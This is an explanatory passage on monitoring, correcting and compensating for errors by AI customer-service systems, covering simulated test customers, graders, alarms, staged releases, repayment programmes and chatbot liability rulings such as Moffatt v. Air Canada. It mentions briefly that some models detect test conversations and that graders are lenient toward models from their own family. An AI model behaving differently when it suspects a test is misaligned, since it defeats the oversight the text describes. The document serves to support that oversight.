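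Others revealed rules that nobody had written down, such as how long a customer's status takes to update after she has met a promotion's requirements. Analysing the results took about a day, and editing the documents took about five. If a human agent at the shop had correctly told customers that the period started on delivery, those replies would have shown up as a contradiction. A company can do this only if it keeps the human agents' replies when it replaces the team.

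**Test customers.** Before GAO's staff called the Medicare helpline, they agreed on the right answers with the agency that ran it, and the human agents didn't know which callers were testing them. The shop could run a similar test every night, with a simulated customer who asks to return a parcel that took a week to arrive and was delivered 28 days ago. The AI system would refuse the return on the first night after the bad edit, and the shop would know by morning. Testing 100 policies in five wordings each would take 500 conversations a night.

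Test results have to arrive quickly. Medicare had its own programme of about 300 test calls a month, but the agency received the reports four to five months later. Test customers also need realistic accounts. When GAO repeated its test in 2006 with 500 calls, about a third of the answers were inadequate, according to California Healthline's *Drug Benefit Help Line Offers Inadequate Answers*. The White House (2006) objected that the callers were not actual beneficiaries. That doesn't excuse wrong answers to general questions, but the shop can't use an invented customer to test an answer that depends on a real order, so it should place some real orders for its tests.

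Atreya and colleagues built about 3,000 simulated customers to test NatWest's AI system. A language model played each one, using the transcript of a real phone call and details of the customer and the transaction. The classification in the bank's case records, such as fraud, scam or dispute, served as the correct answer. Using real cases makes the customers realistic, but if staff misclassified a case, the test counts the AI system's correct classification as an error.

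Companies can also buy such tests. *Testing the Testers* (2025) found that three commercial platforms for testing voice agents judged calls correctly 87%, 76% and 63% of the time. Before relying on a platform, a buyer should have people grade a few hundred of the buyer's own calls and compare their grades with the platform's. Some models can detect that a conversation is a test, so test conversations should look like real ones and arrive through the same channels.

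Adding a second grader from another developer costs little and removes the extra leniency that graders show towards models from their own family. The second grader's verdicts are most useful where they differ from the first's, because at least one must be wrong. People can read those conversations first. Agreement between the graders is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

Human review of unflagged conversations is the only way to learn how much the graders miss on real contacts, but it requires a large sample. In the earlier example, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged conversations contain a serious error. If reviewers read 300 of them, they have about a 47% chance of finding at least one error, and they need to read about 1,400 for a 95% chance. Even if they find none in 300, the grader could still be missing 94 errors a day, which would mean it catches less than half of all errors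 instead of 80%.

To avoid automation bias, reviewers should give their own verdict before they see the grader's. They also need access to the delivery dates, payments and terms of sale. If the company can afford to have people read 300 conversations a day, a reasonable start is 100 that the graders flagged, 100 picked at random from the unflagged ones, and one from each of the 100 topics. The reviewers won't get through all 575 flagged conversations, but many of the real errors among them will have the same cause.

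An alarm can alert the company to a sudden shift in any number it records by topic, including transfers to human agents, refusals and the grader's flags. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a rising transfer rate for a newly launched product, which individual test conversations may not reveal.

Alarms work even with a mediocre grader, because they compare the number of conversations it flags with the number it usually flags. Suppose a topic gets 100 conversations a day and the grader normally flags five, all by mistake. Then an update to the AI system makes 20 of the answers wrong. If the grader catches 80% of these, it flags 16 wrong answers and about four correct ones, for a total of about 20. An alarm set at 13 flags would almost certainly go off that day.

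The company has to set the threshold based on the number of topics. If each of 100 topics has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a normal day, there will be about one false alarm every day, and people will soon ignore the alarms. A threshold of 13 flags lowers the chance to about 0.15% for each topic, or roughly one false alarm a week across all 100. A topic with only five conversations a day can never reach 13 flags in a day, so the company should add up its flags over several days before comparing the total with a threshold.

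A faulty document that the grader also reads will hardly change the number of flags, so the company still needs the alarm on refusals.

A new grader can set off alarms or silence them even when the AI system's answers haven't changed. If T-Tech had switched its grader from GPT-5.5 to Kimi K3, the number of flags would have fallen by more than 80%. To avoid this, the company can keep a few hundred conversations that people have already checked, run every new grader on them, and reset the alarms before switching.

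## Correcting a mistake and compensating the customers it reached

Once a complaint, an alarm or a reviewer has exposed a wrong answer, the company has to stop the AI system from repeating it, correct the cause, and find the customers who already received it. Different people do these jobs, so if the company hasn't decided in advance who may do each one, it can spend days settling that by email while the system keeps giving the wrong answer.

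### Stopping the wrong answer

The mildest measure is to pause one topic and send its customers to human agents. In the running example, a given policy accounts for 100 of the 10,000 contacts a day, so pausing it sends about ten extra cases an hour to the ten remaining agents. That uses up their spare capacity, so pausing a second topic would start a queue. Switching off the whole system would send them 1,000 cases an hour, but they can finish only 60.

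An off switch is therefore only useful if the company has something to put in the system's place, such as the previous version, or a form where customers can leave their details, with a promised reply by the next day. The previous version is quick to restore, but it helps only if it gave the right answer. The online shop that counted its 30 days from the order date could also keep the system running and have a person check its refusals before they are sent, which is a small job at 30 refusals a week.

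The person on each shift who can pause a topic should also be able to switch off the whole system without asking permission, and should then tell the head of customer service. Turning it back on should require approval from two people, at least one from outside the service team, because a manager whose bonus depends on the self-service rate has a reason to restart it too early.

If a supplier runs the system, the contract has to grant these powers. Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses*, a note from a British law firm, warns that a business remains liable when it buys its AI tools from someone else, and advises negotiating rights to audit the supplier and to remedy problems. The switch also needs to work outside the supplier's office hours, including at weekends.

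Before anyone changes the AI system, an engineer should save a copy of the faulty version so the team can reproduce the error and work out which customers it reached.

### Finding the source

An engineer can usually tell which of the AI system's four parts is at fault by rerunning the stored conversation and changing one part at a time.

| Possible source | How to test it | Who decides on the fix |
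|---|---|---|
| Company document | Compare the passage the system retrieved with the terms of sale | The owner of the policy, such as the returns manager |
| Instruction | Remove it and run the conversation again | The person responsible for the AI system |
| Software tool | Repeat its calculation by hand from independent records | The engineers who maintain the tool |
| Model | If the other three are correct, repeat the conversation many times and count the wrong answers | The person responsible for the AI system, who can reword the input or change the model |

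Correcting a mistake is much easier if the company has kept the AI system's parts separate. At the bank Nubank, the instructions, step-by-step routines, reply templates and tool descriptions each have their own version number. Gupta and colleagues report that the team can trace a failure to one part and replace it without changing the rest. The bank also logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call.

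Sometimes an error comes from both the model and an ambiguous sentence, which one model may read correctly while its successor misreads it. Rewriting the sentence is then the better fix, because human agents and the next model will read it too.

### When a fix breaks something else

Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, had a website chatbot that told people the company's two managing directors were medical specialists. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. In April 2025 the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter, and the company immediately had the chatbot switched off. According to the court judgment, which the association published, the company's contractor then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that removed the word from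 replies.

The false claim stopped. But the company had also advertised staff doctors who really were specialists, and a patient who asked about one of them would presumably now get an evasive answer. A page listing each doctor's qualifications might have solved the problem without this side effect, though someone would have had to test that the chatbot used it.

Patching the AI system's instructions can also hide an error in the underlying guidance. Suppose the shop tells the system to count from the delivery date but leaves the faulty guidance unchanged. The remaining human agents will keep refusing refunds, a grader that reads the guidance will mark the system's correct answers as errors, and the fault will return as soon as someone removes the added instruction. The returns manager therefore has to correct every copy of the rule, including those in help pages and reply templates.

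Even a good fix needs testing on the other policies. If a change to the instructions has a 0.5% chance of breaking each of the 99 other policies, the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.995⁹⁹, or about 39%. If 100 customers a day ask about each policy, the change would correct 100 answers a day and spoil about 50 on average.

Running the full set of test conversations overnight takes little effort and is worth doing even when only one step of a routine has changed. Parts of the prompt with separate version numbers still reach the model together, and new wording in one can change how the model interprets another. Gupta and colleagues write that changing one step does not require testing the entire prompt again, which may be reasonable for a step the system receives only when it handles one kind of request. The tests should also cover both sides of the corrected rule, because a system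 corrected for being too strict may start to approve returns on day 45.

Nubank runs its full evaluation before any model change, and its move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 shows why. GPT-4.1 looked up customers' data before answering, although nobody had told it to. GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly and skipped the lookup unless told to do it. A customer asking where her card was could have received a reply that wasn't based on the tracking record.

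The older model called its tools first whenever an answer depended on customer data, without being instructed to. The GPT-5 version was worse at this essential task until someone added one instruction to do it. With that instruction, it failed less often than the older model on every criterion except conciseness, and it did better with real customers.

### Releasing the corrected version

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of customers first and expands the release only if the measurements remain acceptable. Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic and monitors the self-service rate, customer satisfaction, errors, and transfers to human agents. After the graders had eliminated the unpromising versions of its card delivery system, the remaining ones all started at 1%.

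At 1%, the service in the running example would send 100 conversations a day to the new version. Reviewers can read 300 a day, and they should read all 100 because averages are nearly useless with so few conversations. A version that misreads one policy gives about one extra wrong answer a day, which ordinary variation would hide. Topics that few customers ask about also need test customers, because a question that ten people a day ask would reach the new version only once in ten days.

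A small release limits how many customers an error reaches after the first complaint, but it doesn't make customers more likely to complain. At the earlier complaint rate of 20%, the shop still needs 14 wrong refusals to be 95% sure of at least one complaint. A misread returns policy affects 14 customers in under two hours at full traffic and in 14 days at 1%. If the company then takes two days to investigate, it misinforms another 200 customers at full traffic, but only two at 1%.

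Corrections need different treatment from other updates because the company already knows the old version is wrong. If 1% of customers get the corrected version, the other 99% keep getting the mistake. The company can have human agents handle the topic until the new version has passed its tests. A simple correction to a document, such as replacing "order" with "delivery", can go to everybody after one round of tests, while a new model should go to a small share of customers first.

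### A year of wrong answers

How much does fast correction make up for errors that reach everyone? Suppose the AI system in the running example misreads one policy and the company finds out after 14 days. With 100 customers a day asking about that policy, 1,400 have received a wrong answer. If only 1% of traffic had gone to the faulty version, 14 would have.

Together, the 200 human agents give an average of five wrong answers a day about the same policy, or 70 in 14 days. If the company then retrains them and this removes four-fifths of the errors, one wrong answer a day remains. That adds 351 over the rest of the year and brings the team's total to 421.

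The AI system has only a 5% chance of misreading the policy, and its correction is complete, so its expected total is 5% of 1,400, or 70 misinformed customers. When it does misread a policy, it misinforms more than three times as many customers as the team. The table shows what happens if detection takes longer, with the team's total held at 421.

| Days until the company detects the system's error | Wrong answers if the system misread the policy | Expected wrong answers |
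|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,400 | 70 |
| 84 | 8,400 | 420 |
| 180 | 18,000 | 900 |
| 365 | 36,500 | 1,825 |

If the company takes more than about 84 days to notice the AI system's errors, the system gives more wrong answers than the human team even on average. This assumes that the company would still have noticed the team's errors after 14 days. If both took equally long to notice, the team's total would also grow, to 365 plus four for each day of delay, and the system would give fewer wrong answers on average for any delay of less than a year. On these assumptions, replacement increases the expected number of wrong answers only if it also makes errors harder to notice, which is a real danger when 190 of the 200 people who might notice them have left.

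The result also depends heavily on how well retraining works. If retraining removed all of the team's errors, the team's total would also be 70.

Using the AI system looks much less risky with 100 policies than with one. The system misreads about five of them and gives 7,000 wrong answers before correction, while the team gives 42,100 over the year. The system would have to misread more than 30 policies to do worse than the team, which is practically impossible if each misreading is independent.

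But one update can change every conversation at once. If a new model stopped looking up customers' data and a third of its answers were wrong as a result, it would give more wrong answers in 13 days than the team did in a year. Somebody would probably notice such a large failure sooner, but updates still deserve more caution than any single policy. A staged release is the cheapest protection against a bad update.

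### Finding and repaying everyone affected

The complaints that expose an error usually come from a minority of the people it harmed. If 20% of the 1,400 misinformed customers complain and the company repays only them, the other 1,120 get nothing.

Financial firms have a lot of experience with such repayments. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates them, oversaw more than A$7 billion in payments to about 8.42 million consumers over seven years, according to ifa's *ASIC urges licensees to strengthen remediation procedures*. That is an average of about A$830 each, far more than most refund disputes at an online shop involve. ASIC's method would also work for an online shop, although its rules don't apply to one.

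According to Mondaq's summary of the rules, firms should start remediation as soon as they become aware of a failure that has cost consumers money, without waiting for complaints. They should look for affected customers from the date they reasonably suspect the failure first caused a loss. For the shop, that is the day of the bad edit rather than that of the first complaint. When ASIC reviewed firms' policies, it found some that could inappropriately shorten this period.

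The shop can list every refusal since the edit and compare the request date with the courier's delivery date. That finds customers who formally asked for a refund, but misses those who only asked whether they could still return something and gave up when told they couldn't. To find them, the shop also has to search the conversations. Customers who got the wrong rule from a human agent or a help page belong on the list too.

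A company needs records of its conversations to identify the customers a mistake reached. If it deletes conversations after 90 days and discovers after a year that its AI has been giving a wrong answer, it can identify at most a quarter of the people who asked. ASIC's *Making it right* (2022), a guide to running a repayment programme, says that firms with missing records may sometimes need to make assumptions that favour the consumer. If a delivery date is missing, for instance, a shop could assume that the parcel came late. The guide also recommends that firms document how they calculated losses and offer only outcomes they could comfortably justify in public.

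The shop should then write to each customer, explain the mistake and offer the refund without requiring a claim form. Some customers will have given the unwanted item away, so requiring its return would exclude people the shop had told to keep it. Where no return is needed, refunding the original card directly is safest, because an unexpected email asking for bank details looks like fraud.

The payment software must also be safe to run twice. Otherwise, a repayment program that crashes halfway and restarts could pay hundreds of customers double. Nubank designs its action tools to be safe to repeat because language models sometimes retry a call that has already worked.

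The finance director normally approves the money. Someone responsible for complaints or legal compliance should have to approve the list of customers and the search period, because the head of customer service may be paying the compensation from the budget that the AI system was supposed to reduce. Finally, the person responsible for the system adds the case to the nightly tests so that the same error can't come back unnoticed.

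### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the best-known dispute over a chatbot's mistake, Air Canada detected the error and reported it internally but still didn't repay the customer. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

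Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but also pointed to the link. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The order to pay came more than a year after the admission.

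Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

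The decision awards Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, but the fares, charges and taxes it lists add up to C$670.88. Two of its sums are off by C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. A company that repays 1,400 people should have someone check the amounts independently.

The decision is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada neither said what kind of chatbot it used nor produced the contract terms it relied on. Rivers therefore had little reason to explain what reasonable care would have involved. A company that tests its AI system every night can't tell from this case whether that testing would count as reasonable care.

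### Later rulings

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm went further in May 2026. It treated false answers from Aesthetify's chatbot as the company's own commercial conduct, although nobody disputed that the documents supplied to the chatbot were correct on this point. In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), Marian Klingebiel of Unverzagt Law analyses the ruling and concludes that under German unfair competition law, whoever puts a chatbot on their website bears the risk that it makes things up. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

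Aesthetify had argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, but the court found that the company had control over it because it had easily stopped the false answers. The judges added that patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the company could reasonably have checked the answers before launch. They also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes. They left open whether a company is responsible when a customer provokes a false answer with a leading question.

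Aesthetify fixed its chatbot within weeks, but a court still issued an injunction against it because it had refused to sign a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a regional court in Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over false statements about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries. Unlike Aesthetify, Google had not corrected the statements, even after a warning letter, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

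A Chinese court reached a different result. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes a general-purpose AI assistant that gave a user false information and promised to pay ¥100,000 if its answer proved wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim and did not treat the promise as the provider's own. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the provider had met its duty of care by using the industry's common accuracy measures and warning users about errors. The ruling may not help a shop whose assistant explains the shop's own refund policy, since that is very different from answering questions about anything.

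DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), interprets the Canadian and German decisions as signs that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness. That fits the German case better than the Canadian one, *Moffatt*, which was based on a lack of reasonable care. The law firm knew of no similar American decision by June 2026. But a California law, AB 316, already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. South Africa had no reported case by October either. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, expect its courts to find the reasoning in *Moffatt* plausible.

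Chatbots also make mistakes in the customer's favour. In 2026 a chatbot at a BMW dealership in Toronto offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car, apparently because it confused his loan balance with the purchase price. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that an employee noticed and withdrew the offer, and that the dealership reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC contacted the dealership.

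No court ruled on that offer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that American law on apparent authority could bind companies in such cases, because the test is what the business led the customer to believe its chatbot could do, not what it had privately allowed. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Limiting what the system can promise is therefore more useful to a company than having an employee withdraw the promise later.

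### Whether liability makes companies look for errors

Few people go to a tribunal over a small refund, so companies have less reason to find errors early than if they had to pay for every wrong answer. Suppose the 1,400 misinformed customers each lose 40, or 56,000 in total, and 1% of them, or 14 people, claim and win. The company repays 560. Even if each of the 14 cases costs it another 500 in fees and staff time, it pays 7,560 in total and keeps 55,440 that belongs to the other customers.

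These claims alone would cost the company as much as its customers lost only if each one cost it 4,000, which is 100 times the customer's loss. Moffatt's award covered only the difference in fares, interest and a fee.

Liability can discourage companies from looking for errors, because one that searches its records and repays everyone pays 56,000, while one that waits for claims pays 7,560. A company that knows of a problem can have a legal duty to act quickly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warns in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that businesses which don't may end up breaking the law, and it also tells them to monitor their AI agents. If companies had to act on known problems but didn't have to monitor for them, the law would favour those that avoid finding any.

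Lawsuits by associations avoid the problem of small claims. No patient had to prove a loss in the Aesthetify case, and the company now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further breach, which gives it a strong reason to check after every update that the correction still works. But the injunction covers only false claims about the two directors' specialist titles, so it gives the company no direct reason to look for other mistakes.

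ASIC's approach addresses the money more directly. Mallesons' *New regulatory guidance on consumer remediation* explains that firms must not profit from a failure. They must make reasonable efforts to find everyone affected, with an exception for very small sums owed to former customers whose payment details they lack. Money they can't pay out may go to charity or to an unclaimed money scheme. Under such a rule, the shop would lose the 56,000 even if no customer complained, provided somebody discovered the error. ASIC found that firms had often invested too little in their systems to identify failures and to repay customers in time.

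A company can give itself the same incentive without waiting for a law. Each month, reviewers estimate from a random sample how much money the AI system has wrongly refused customers, and the finance director moves that amount from the customer service budget into a repayment fund. The head of customer service then gains nothing by leaving errors undiscovered, and the money is already set aside when the company finds the customers it owes.
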